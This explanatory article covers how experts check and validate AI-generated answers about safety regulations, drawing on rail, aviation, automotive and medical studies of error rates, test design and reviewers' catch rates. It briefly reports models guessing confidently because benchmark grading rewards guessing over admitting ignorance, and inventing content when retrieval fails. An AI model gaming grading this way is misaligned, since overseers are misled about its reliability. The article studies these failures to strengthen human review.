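# How experts should check AI-generated answers in safety-critical regulated fields

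## What does it mean to check an AI-generated answer in a regulated safety field?

Rail, aviation, nuclear power and medicine are regulated safety fields. A company in one of them needs qualified people to show that its products and procedures meet written rules. Engineers, inspectors and regulators have begun using language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, to answer questions about those rules and draft safety documents. The model's unchecked output is a generated answer, which a qualified person is then supposed to check.

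Specialists ask questions that are routine in their work. A railway engineer, for example, asks which requirement applies to a signalling system. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this at the company NIER Engineering. The tool covers three specifications for the European Rail Traffic Management System, one of which is 701 pages long and has tables that continue over several pages. An aviation specialist asks how to show compliance. For drones, the information needed to answer may be scattered across binding rules, "acceptable means of compliance" (ways of meeting a rule that the authority already accepts), guidance and national interpretations, according to *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi,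 2026).

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts hazard scenarios for safety analysts. The analyst enters a bad outcome, such as damage to an airliner on final approach in clear weather. The tool returns a set of contributing factors, a short description of how they combine, and links to the most similar incidents in a NASA database of confidential reports. The paper presents the scenarios as candidates that an expert still has to review.

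### What makes an answer right

In an invented example, a rule requires a trackside radio unit to report its condition every 60 seconds. A new edition, in force since January, cut the interval to 30 seconds. The clause covers only lines above a certain speed, an annex four hundred pages later exempts tunnels, and a second document defines "report". An engineer working on a tunnel on a fast line asks an AI for the interval and gets "60 seconds", with a clause number. The answer is wrong because the old edition has lapsed and the tunnel is exempt anyway, even though the clause exists and the old edition did contain that figure.

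A correct answer applies the governing clause from the edition now in force, within its scope, and accounts for its exceptions and cross-references. It also depends on the facts of the case, which are not in any rulebook. A language model cannot take the tunnel into account unless somebody mentions it. For drones, Immordino and colleagues list facts that users tend to leave out: the aircraft's class marking, the population density below it, the class of airspace, and the assumptions about keeping the drone inside its planned volume. They want their assistant to prompt the user for any missing value, explain why it matters, and never make one up.

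Answers can go wrong through hallucinations or omissions. A hallucination is a statement that neither the sources nor the facts support, such as a clause number that does not exist. An omission is something the answer needed to say but didn't, such as the tunnel exemption. A checker can catch a false clause number by looking it up, but can't catch an omission this way because the missing information isn't in the answer.

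For hazard lists, omissions are the bigger worry. Mascia and colleagues give each scenario a plausibility score, which counts how many of the possible combinations of its causes have occurred at least once, together with that outcome, in past reports. They distinguish this measure of precedent from probability. The score helps an analyst judge the scenarios on the list, but it doesn't help with hazards the tool never listed.

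### How a language model arrives at an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training in two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever its output is wrong. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. In use, the model builds its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece by how probable it is given everything before it. This procedure doesn't include looking anything up in a rulebook. The model's training also doesn't cover any edition of the rulebook published afterwards.

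Language models are useful because probable text is often true, but it cannot always be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pre-training would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were correct. These errors come from facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but birthdays have none to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. The paper did not study regulations, but a clause number in a specialist signalling standard seems much more like a birthday than a spelling rule.

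Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests push the other way. Most of the popular ones give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

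*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and answering at 60% confidence loses three points on average. Safety work would want grading of this second kind. Developers have mostly built their models to do well under the first.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages in a chosen set of documents and the model then answers from them.

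1. Software splits the documents into passages. The rail tool cuts them at about 1,000 characters, with some overlap between neighbours.
2. Software retrieves the passages that best match the question. Typically it turns the question and every passage into a list of numbers that stands for the meaning, and ranks the passages by how closely the lists agree. Many systems add an ordinary keyword search. The rail tool usually retrieves three passages, while the drone assistant starts from a pool of 50 and keeps 10.
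3. The model receives the question together with the retrieved passages and writes an answer, often with references.

Retrieval helps because the model can draw on the current edition, if somebody has loaded it, and the reader gets something to check the answer against. But each step can introduce errors. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give small examples in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, from a system they built on public test questions. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the passage that gave the reason, because that passage said only "the country" and the name appeared in the previous one. Regulations are full of similar phrases, such as "this equipment" and "the above requirement". In another example, the system had to find out how much money a company raised in a certain month.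 The retrieved passages did not cover fundraising, but it answered that the company had raised none. A compliance tool that made the same mistake with a standard would conclude that no requirement applies because the retrieved passages mention none, which is one of the most serious errors it could make.

Finding the right passage does not guarantee a correct answer either. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which describes another such system, attributes 32.5% of the system's failures to retrieval and 31.0% to flawed answers written with the correct evidence at hand. The test used general-knowledge questions, and the split will differ for technical rules, but a genuine citation to the right clause still does not show that the answer is correct.

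The rail tool had the most trouble with questions whose answers were spread across distant parts of a specification. This matters because exceptions and cross-references spread out many regulatory answers in the same way. The rail tool and the drone assistant also miss any requirement that appears only in a figure, because their developers left images out. Kalai and colleagues add that the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing useful. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have generally become less likely, but that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical fields need. The error rate for answers about safety rules has to be measured, and it varies a lot with the tool and the questions.

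### Verifying an answer, validating a tool

Checking covers two jobs that people easily confuse. Verifying an answer means comparing it with the governing text and the facts of the case. Validating a tool means testing it, before people rely on it, to show that it is good enough for a stated use.

Russo and colleagues did the second job. Ten engineers wrote questions about the three specifications, with the answers they expected. Five testers who knew nothing about how the tool worked internally then rated its replies, and the developers revised it between rounds. In the third release, the testers still gave 15% of the answers the lowest mark. A company can use a result like that to decide whether to deploy the tool and for what, but an engineer cannot use it to tell whether a particular answer is bad. The result also does not carry over to a fourth specification that nobody tested. An engineer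 who verifies forty answers learns whether those forty are correct, but not how reliable the tool is on other questions.

Some automatic checks sound like verification but are much weaker. Mascia and colleagues count a hazard scenario as valid if it has the required format, fills in the required fields, uses only permitted values and ends in the outcome the analyst asked for. A scenario could meet all four criteria and still describe something that cannot happen. The developers know this and measure realism separately by comparing each scenario with the nearest real report.

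Trust is an attitude, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as related to reliance but distinct from it. An inspector may distrust a tool but sign its output anyway when tired, or think highly of it and still check every answer against the standard. Inspectors' actions, rather than their trust in the tool, determine what reaches the railway or the hospital ward.

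Checking too little is called overreliance. Researchers usually use the term for adopting a wrong output or handing over a task that the person should have kept. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* also counts accepting incomplete outputs, so it covers omissions. For safety work, it is useful to define overreliance slightly more widely, as accepting generated output that is wrong or checking it less than its error rate and the stakes require. By this definition, an engineer who signs fifty answers without reading them has relied too much on AI, even if all fifty are correct.

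The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting correct output. It wastes time, and the reviewer may replace the output with something worse. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people use automation, called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse." Avoiding both requires what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct output from incorrect output and act on the difference. The rate at which reviewers agree with the tool doesn't measure this ability, because a reviewer who accepts 95% of the answers may have rejected only the wrong ones, or may have rejected correct ones and accepted the errors.

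Automation bias leads people to rely too heavily on automated tools instead of looking for evidence themselves. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear safety review, describes two forms. A reviewer may accept a wrong finding even though other evidence contradicts it, or may overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Inexperience is only one of several reasons qualified people do this.

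### Why "a human reviews it" is not a result

A company's promise that a human will review every generated answer doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will catch errors. Stein warns that a person can sign off on an AI system's output without really examining it, and asks the question that matters: "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

Two numbers answer it. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds and corrects. The residual error rate is the share of answers that are still wrong after checking. If a fraction *e* of the answers is wrong and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of those, the residual error rate is

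*r* = *e* × (1 − *c*),

provided that reviewers never spoil a correct answer. If they spoil a fraction *s* of the correct ones, *s* × (1 − *e*) comes on top.

Suppose an AI tool gets 10% of its answers wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of all answers go out wrong. The company then buys a better tool that gets only 4% wrong. Because reviewers now rarely see a mistake, they grow less watchful and catch only 25% of the errors. As a result, 3% of answers go out wrong, even though the tool is better and the written procedure has not changed. Stein expects nuclear reviewers to become less watchful in this way, but grants that direct evidence from that field is limited. Most of the controlled experiments that measure this effect come from medicine.

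An organisation cannot measure the catch rate in daily work, because nobody knows about the errors that got through. It can instead use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the material to see whether reviewers find them. Stein recommends repeating such blind tests periodically, since technical validation at deployment cannot show how people will check answers after two years with a reliable tool.

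Adding a second reviewer reliably lowers the residual error rate only if the second check is independent, meaning that it is no more likely to fail when the first author or checker has failed. If two reviewers each miss 40% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, 16% get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and skims, or searches with the same tool that missed the tunnel exemption, the share that gets past both can stay close to 40%.

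## How accurate are generated answers about safety rules, and what can a test show?

Generated answers about safety rules probably have no single error rate, and nobody has measured one. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation Method for Question Answering on Airworthiness Regulations* (2025) describes a tool for aircraft certification rules that got 13% of multiple-choice questions wrong and 66% of questions that asked it to supply a missing term, with the same model and documents in both tests. Most published tests use models from 2024 or 2025, which newer ones have overtaken, so their percentages date quickly. Their findings about where the tools fail, and how hard it is to mark the answers fairly, should stay useful for longer.

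### A rail tool over three releases

Russo and colleagues give the fullest account from rail. Their tool answers questions about three European train-control specifications. Confidentiality agreements required it to run on the company's own machines, which limited the choice to small models. In spring 2024 they tried Zephyr, Mistral and Falcon, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They dropped Falcon early because its answers contained long strings of repeated words.

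Ten engineers wrote 68 questions (the paper also gives the number as 67), each with the answer they expected and the words of the specification that supported it. They then marked answers from Zephyr and Mistral as wrong, partly correct or completely correct, without knowing which model had written which. Over two rounds of marking, each model got 36 "completely correct" marks out of 136, or 26%. The team chose Zephyr because fewer of its answers were marked wrong, then trained it further on 2,831 question-and-answer pairs written by another model and 665 written by the company's engineers.

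Five testers asked the first release 108 questions, 68 from the engineers and 40 new ones. They rated each answer from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and did the same for two later releases.

| Release | Model | Rated 1 | Rated 4 | Published mean | Mean worked out from the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Zephyr with extra training | 44% | 23% | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| Second | Zephyr with extra training | 30% | 39% | 2.69 | 2.7 |
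| Third | Gemma 3 (2025) | 15% | 62% | 3.21 | 3.2 |

The published mean for the first release can't be right. Another 13% of the answers got a 2 and 20% got a 3, so the mean is

0.44 × 1 + 0.13 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.23 × 4 = 2.22.

The figure of 1.25 would nearly fit if somebody had scored that round from 0 to 3. With the corrected figure, the tool improved by about half a point with each release, whereas the published means suggest a much bigger improvement after the first round.

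For the second release, the team added keyword search to the search by meaning and told the model to reason step by step. For the third, it separated the tables from the running text, wrote a short overview of each table by hand, and replaced Zephyr with Gemma 3, a newer model with only 4 billion parameters. Because the team changed the model and its handling of tables at the same time, the ratings can't show which change helped more.

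The testers also found that in the first release, answers got worse after about three questions in the same conversation, and the model tended to make up meanings for acronyms when the search found little. The second release handled short and medium-sized tables but not long ones. It also made up more when the search returned unrelated passages, and rephrasing the question, which most users would try, did not always help. In the third release, most of the remaining bad answers came from questions about scattered clauses, and the model still could not handle diagrams.

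In the third release, 77% of the answers scored either 1 or 4. This split would be useful if readers could recognize the bad answers, but Russo and colleagues did not measure whether someone without the specification open could tell them from the good ones.

The last set of ratings is probably slightly too high. The engineers' questions appeared in every round, and between rounds the developers fixed the problems testers had complained about. The testers were also told to consult the specification when in doubt, so a wrong answer that raised no doubt could have earned a 4, at least on the new questions, which had no expected answer for comparison.

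### Checking project documents against a standard

A compliance question is harder to mark than a question about what a rule requires, because the answer also depends on a project's own documents. Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Retrieval for Operational Technology Cybersecurity Compliance Using Large Language Models*, tested a system that reads a rail project's cybersecurity documents and judges whether they meet the standards. An expert marked its answers to 44 questions. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, saw only the project documents, 19 answers were correct, 17 partly correct and 6 wrong. When the system also retrieved passages from the standards, 27 were correct, 9 partly correct and 6 wrong. Both sets of counts add up to 42, so two questions are missing. Bolton and colleagues think the number of wrong answers did not fall because the search had missed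 the relevant part of the project documents in those cases, which extra context can't make up for.

Another model, Llama 3.1, also checked the answers for hallucinations. It flagged 1 of the 44 answers (2%) from the version given only project documents and 10 (23%) from the version also given the standards, even though the second version was better. Llama 3.1 had apparently counted material from the standards as unsupported because it did not come from the project documents. The 2% rate also meant little, because the expert had found more than half of the first version's answers incomplete or wrong.

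The train-control tool has an automatic filter with a similar weakness. It compares each answer with the retrieved passages and blocks the answer if their meanings are too far apart. An answer that gives 60 seconds where the passage gives 30 would very likely get through, because only one number differs.

*Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. A safety assessor rated answers to 56 questions on a scale of 0 to 10, without knowing which version of the system had written them. GPT-4o-mini, also from 2024, averaged 6.50 before fine-tuning and 6.98 after.

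The training material for that experiment gives a rough idea of how much expert correction generated answers need. GPT-4o had written 3,422 model answers. Assessors checked about a tenth of them, changed something in roughly 30% of those and made major changes to about 5%. The team considered this good enough and did not check the rest. If the checked answers were typical, about 150 of the unchecked ones needed major changes.

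### Aviation rules

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 language models, without documents to consult, on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations and the rules of the UN's aviation agency (ICAO) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). As of 29 June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score at 82.7%, followed by GPT-5 at 80.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.0% each. The best score in early 2025 was about 75%. With 300 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the order of the top four could be due to chance.

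Brooker and Hughes estimate that experts score about 95%, but this figure is much less reliable than the others. It comes from a small number of visitors to a 2025 trade exhibition who volunteered to answer some of the questions under uncontrolled conditions. The twelve-point gap between the best model and the experts is therefore only a rough estimate.

Across 31 models, the average failure rate was about 23% for both ground operations and ICAO rules, but 53% for US rules. Part of that 53% is due to flaws in the test. On two of the hardest questions, nearly all the models gave the same answer, which fitted the regulation better than the official one, and Brooker and Hughes corrected the key. They suspect that a few other official answers are also wrong, and four of the US questions depend on a figure that the models were not given.

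Other failures were real errors. One question asked which safety cones a ground crew must place around an arriving aircraft. The source manual requires a cone under the tail, but nearly every model chose a cone at each wingtip, which the manual does not require. Wingtip cones are common practice at airports, so an experienced reviewer might well make the same mistake.

Pre-Flight doesn't let a model answer "I don't know", so it can't show when a model is guessing. Brooker and Hughes cite research in which models often expressed more confidence than their accuracy justified. A company that writes its own test can let the tool decline to answer and count those refusals separately from wrong answers.

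The airworthiness tool retrieved clauses from Chinese guidance on transport aircraft and passed them to Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024. Its developers had a language model draft 14,752 test questions, which three certification experts corrected and cut to 4,688. The tool correctly answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions, 84% of the true-or-false questions (where guessing would get about half right) and 34% of the fill-in-the-blank questions. At work, engineers rarely have four options to choose from, so the 34% figure may be closest to their experience.

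The tool's accuracy depended partly on how the documents were prepared. With the same model and basic retrieval, it answered 42% of all questions correctly. When the developers split the text by clause and kept each clause's place in the hierarchy of headings, this rose to 60%. Better searching raised it to 70%.

The model made two of its errors after the search had found the right clause. One clause limits the pressure altitude in an aircraft cabin to 8,000 feet under normal operating conditions. The model did not account for that condition and gave the opposite of the correct answer. In the other case, it wrote "load factor" instead of "load amplification factor", which is a different quantity. The automatic marking accepted any answer that contained one of the expected keywords, so it would have passed an answer with the right keyword and the opposite meaning.

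The FAA has also worked with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, on a benchmark called the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE) (2025). The announcement contains no scores. An airline can use ALUE to test its own choice of models on its own documents and questions, running everything on its own machines. For a company with its own procedures, such a test is more useful than someone else's ranking. MITRE plans to add harder tasks, such as reading airspace boundaries from a chart or finding the right flap and thrust settings in an aircraft manual.

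### Hazard analyses

Drafting a hazard analysis differs from answering a question about a rule because no clause contains the answer. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through the diagram of a plant and asks what would happen at each point if, for example, there were no flow or too much pressure. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same diagram and instructions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and to versions of Llama and Gemini. All four produced worksheets whose text was more than 86% similar to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in them were valid. Most of the safeguards they proposed were procedures, which work only if people follow them.

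The similarity score alone would have made the worksheets seem nearly finished. The share of valid scenarios is a much better measure, but neither measure accounts for hazards the model didn't list.

STPA, another method of hazard analysis, looks for control actions that would be unsafe in a given situation. Researchers have tried it with ChatGPT, but *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on language models in safety engineering as mainly case studies of particular systems. Its own test is much larger, with 3,000 real cases from the car industry, and was used on nine models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

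The cases follow ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. For each hazardous event, engineers rate how often the situation arises, how badly people could get hurt, and how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm. A table in the standard turns these ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. The level determines how much safety work the manufacturer has to do, and events below A need only ordinary quality management.

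Most of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 at naming who was at risk. They were poor at tracing how the malfunction would lead to an accident in the particular situation. The best score for that was 0.2. They were also poor at assigning the safety level. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 score, at 0.261. This measure runs from 0 to 1, counts both false and missed assignments, and weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple rules that Wu and colleagues wrote by hand scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions. Two engineers who independently reviewed the cases agreed on about 90% of the ratings, so the task isn't hopelessly subjective.

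The most dangerous mistake in this test is to decide that an event needs no safety level when engineers had given it one. Models that were shown a few worked examples did this in 14.9% of the cases where engineers had assigned a level. The share rose to 41.0% when the instructions also asked them to write out their reasoning first. This is awkward because reviewers would like to see written reasoning, and asking for it is common advice.

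In one case, a car was slowing down from 40 km/h while someone crossed the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged the situation easy to control and assigned level B. The model correctly rated how common and how severe the situation was, but rated it very hard to control, which led to level D. This error would cost the manufacturer money but hurt nobody. In another case, the engineers described a car that accelerates by itself while going downhill, and the model left out the slope. But the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope either, so the model may not have been given that detail.

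All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force. The models also received the malfunction and the traffic situation as inputs. SAFARI therefore gives no evidence on whether a model would find hazards that the engineers had overlooked, as many people hope such a tool will.

### Five kinds of error

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) counts an output as faulty if it contradicts an authoritative source or omits something a competent expert would consider necessary for the task. The cases above suggest five kinds of error under this definition.

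| Error | What is wrong with the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | No source supports it | The train-control tool made up the meaning of an acronym |
| Wrong edition | It follows a text that no longer applies | An assistant gives a 60-second interval after a new edition has cut it to 30 (invented example) |
| Wrong scope | The rule is real but does not apply in this way to this case | The airworthiness tool ignored the words "under normal operating conditions" |
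| Unsupported citation | The cited passage exists but does not support the statement | The drone assistant found the right passage and still failed to back up its sentences with it |
| Omission | A condition, exception or hazard is missing | The drone assistant left out thresholds and exceptions when the evidence lay in several passages |

The last two examples come from a small test in which Immordino and colleagues asked their drone assistant 15 questions. Their percentages don't match the number of questions they report, so the test is better evidence for the kinds of failure than for how often they happen. Hazard analysis adds a sixth kind of failure, wrong judgement, such as rating a situation uncontrollable when the driver has plenty of time to brake.

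Published tests barely cover the problem of outdated editions, because most of the tools that use retrieval work from one fixed set of documents. The tests can also have this problem themselves. In their study of railway software, Bolton and colleagues write that they took their questions from EN 50128, while their tool retrieves from its replacement, EN 50716. Where a requirement changed between the two, the tool could give an answer that is correct under the new standard to a question based on the old one.

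Each kind of error needs its own test questions. To check for invented answers, a tester can ask about something the documents don't cover, where the only correct reply is to say so. To catch answers based on the wrong edition, the tester can load both the old and new texts and ask about clauses that changed. To catch rules applied in the wrong situation, the tester should ask the same question twice with different facts, such as once for a tunnel and once for open track, or leave out the deciding fact so that the tool has to ask for it. To find omissions, the tester needs a list of everything a complete answer must contain, because markers otherwise tend to judge only what is on the page.

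### Building a test set

The best test questions come from the people who will use the tool. Russo and colleagues had engineers write theirs, which is how the test came to include questions whose answers depend on scattered clauses. A model that drafts questions from one clause at a time, as in the airworthiness project, mostly produces questions that one clause can answer. Bolton and colleagues used a more systematic method for railway software. They collected the sentences in the standard that contain the word "shall", split up the long ones, and turned each into a question about whether the project's documents contain the required evidence. With some questions added from internal guidance, they had 577. About 15% referred to another section or an annex, which gives an idea of how often one clause is not enough. A company could combine the two methods, using the standard to cover the requirements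 and engineers' questions to reflect how the tool will be used.

Testers have to keep some questions and documents from the developers. Bolton and colleagues reserved a whole 1,055-page project for their final test, which is stricter than holding back a few questions about familiar documents. Public tests can't offer this protection. The material behind Pre-Flight, for example, is freely available, and Brooker and Hughes can't rule out that some models were trained on it. They are keeping a harder set of questions private.

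The expected answers need checking too. Two of the 300 answer keys in Pre-Flight were wrong, and more are suspect. Russo and colleagues found problems in 40 of the 665 question-and-answer pairs that their engineers had written for training, although most needed only a quick fix. If 1% of the keys are wrong, the test cannot show that a tool is wrong less than 1% of the time. Brooker and Hughes found an easy way to spot bad keys, which is to start with the questions on which many different models agree with each other but disagree with the key.

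Marking should be blind to which model or version wrote an answer, because people who have spent months on a new version want it to be better. The marker should compare every answer with the governing text, including those that look fine.

Experts disagree even when they mark answers blind. In the train-control project, engineers marked the same answers twice, with the answers redistributed among them for the second round. Zephyr's count of completely correct answers rose from 15 to 21 and Mistral's fell from 19 to 17, so Mistral did better in the first round and Zephyr in the second. Two experts should therefore mark each answer separately, and the report should state how often they differed. In SAFARI, a senior engineer settled the disagreements. Sometimes a disagreement shows that the regulation itself is unclear, and the question should then go to the authority instead of being counted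 as an error.

An average error rate over all questions can hide a much higher rate on difficult ones. Suppose that a tool gets 2% of 200 simple look-ups wrong and 30% of 50 questions about scattered clauses. Its overall error rate is 7.6%, but an engineer who mostly asks difficult questions will see up to about four times as many errors as that figure suggests. Testers should therefore report results by difficulty, using features that anybody can recognise before asking, such as a long table, a cross-reference or an exception.

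Errors should also be separated by consequence. In SAFARI, assigning level D when the correct level is B wastes effort, while assigning no level when the correct level is C could put an unsafe car on the road. Both errors lower plain accuracy by the same amount. A company can decide before the test which errors could hurt someone, then report those separately and set a much lower limit on how many it will accept.

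A tester should also ask the same question more than once, because a model can answer differently each time. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same statistical programming task 20 times. Three of the programs did not run. Eight did about as well as the middling entries that human statisticians had submitted to a competition in 2016, and two produced errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. The task did not involve safety rules, and newer models have overtaken this one. Still, a tester who ran it only once could have been badly misled about how well the model did the task. Immordino and colleagues repeated each of their drone assessments ten times and found that the choice of regulatory pathway varied most between runs. The assistant also got that part wrong most often, so unstable answers may be a useful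 warning sign. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose that a tool answers every question in a test correctly. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because the test may have missed the questions it gets wrong. If the tool fails on a fraction *p* of questions of this kind, the chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is

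(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an engineer checks 40 answers and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 7%. It takes about 300 answers with no errors to support a claim of "below 1%", and about 3,000 to support "below 0.1%".

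Few tools will get through such a test without a mistake, and each mistake raises the number of questions needed.

| Errors found | Upper bound | Questions needed for "below 1%" | Questions needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 630 | about 6,300 |

None of the rail tests above had more than a few hundred questions, and all of them found many errors, so they could not have supported a claim of an error rate below 0.1%. Marking 3,000 answers at 15 minutes each would take an expert 750 hours, so few companies will do it. Even an error rate just below 1% leaves work for the person who verifies each answer, because a department that asks 50 questions a week could still receive 26 wrong answers a year.

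The rule also assumes that each question is drawn separately from the kind of work the tool will do, and a test can easily break this assumption. Immordino and colleagues wrote three questions about each of five passages, which provides less evidence than 15 questions about 15 passages would. Each subgroup also needs its own bound. If only 30 of 300 clean answers are about long tables, the bound for long tables is 10%.

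The rule also assumes that the marker notices every error. If the marker notices only a fraction *c*, the bound becomes 3/(*c* × *n*). A marker who catches 80% of errors needs 375 clean answers to support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and one who catches half needs 600. Experiments with reviewers show that catch rates this low are realistic, so a careful tester plants known errors among the answers to measure *c*.

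When a test reveals errors, developers will fix them and run the same questions again. A second run without errors shows that the fixes worked on those questions, but the count towards 300 has to start again with new questions.

Testing also has to start again when the tool changes, which can happen without anyone at the company touching it. Zhou lists several such changes, in which the provider releases a new version of the model, developers adjust the instructions or the search, or somebody updates the documents. Each can alter answers that were previously correct. The company should therefore record the exact version of everything it tested and rerun a fixed set of questions after every change to find out quickly whether something has broken. To make a claim about the error rate, it also needs fresh questions. A new edition of a standard takes the most work because some of the expected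 answers are now wrong. An expert has to check the answer key clause by clause before the test can be used to tell an improvement from a mistake.

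## Do experts catch the errors?

Experts catch some errors in generated text and miss many others. In the experiment closest to everyday draft checking, physicians let through about two thirds of the faulty drafts they received. Most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine. In two nuclear safety studies, specialists reviewed generated documents, but nobody measured what they missed.

Most of the experiments use deliberately planted errors, but they differ in what counts as catching one. Some measure whether the reviewer removed the error, and others whether the reviewer's own conclusion was correct. The percentages below measure somewhat different things, so averaging them would make no sense.

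### Drafts that physicians edited

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors handle messages from patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The model drafts a reply, which the doctor edits and sends. In 2025, Biro and colleagues simulated this task with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, an error counted as caught if the physician removed it before "sending" the reply.

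One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two errors were more dangerous. One draft missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes.

Four of the 18 draft replies (22%) were wrong. On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of these faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed any given error, 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Because the physicians caught only a third of the faulty drafts on average, about 15% of the replies were still wrong after review.

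Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital audit that treated edits as proof of checking would have counted those drafts as checked.

In a survey after the exercise, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

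The two-thirds figure is rough. It comes from 80 decisions (20 physicians, four errors each). If those decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, but it is wider because they involve the same physicians and the same four errors. A different set of four errors could easily have given a different result. All the physicians also worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing the reply themselves.

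### Advice that physicians could ignore

A physician who edits a model's draft starts from the model's words. If asking the model is optional, the physician can form an opinion first and may not read the advice at all, which should limit the harm when the advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 to test whether physicians catch errors in AI advice. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. Half of them could consult sound recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the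 physicians could also use conventional references. Consulting the AI's advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning, which is a less direct measure than a count of errors caught. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's registration, describes the scoring. For each case, a physician earns points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing findings that support or oppose them, choosing the best one, and proposing sensible next steps. The markers didn't know which group a physician belonged to.

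Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

This average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because it includes the three cases for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three would be twice as large, or about 28 points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. On the same assumption, the second group would have been right about 62% of the time on the three cases with planted errors. The assumption could be wrong, since a physician who spots one planted error may start to distrust the sound advice as well. Some of the physicians also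 never looked at the advice, so the 62% doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors.

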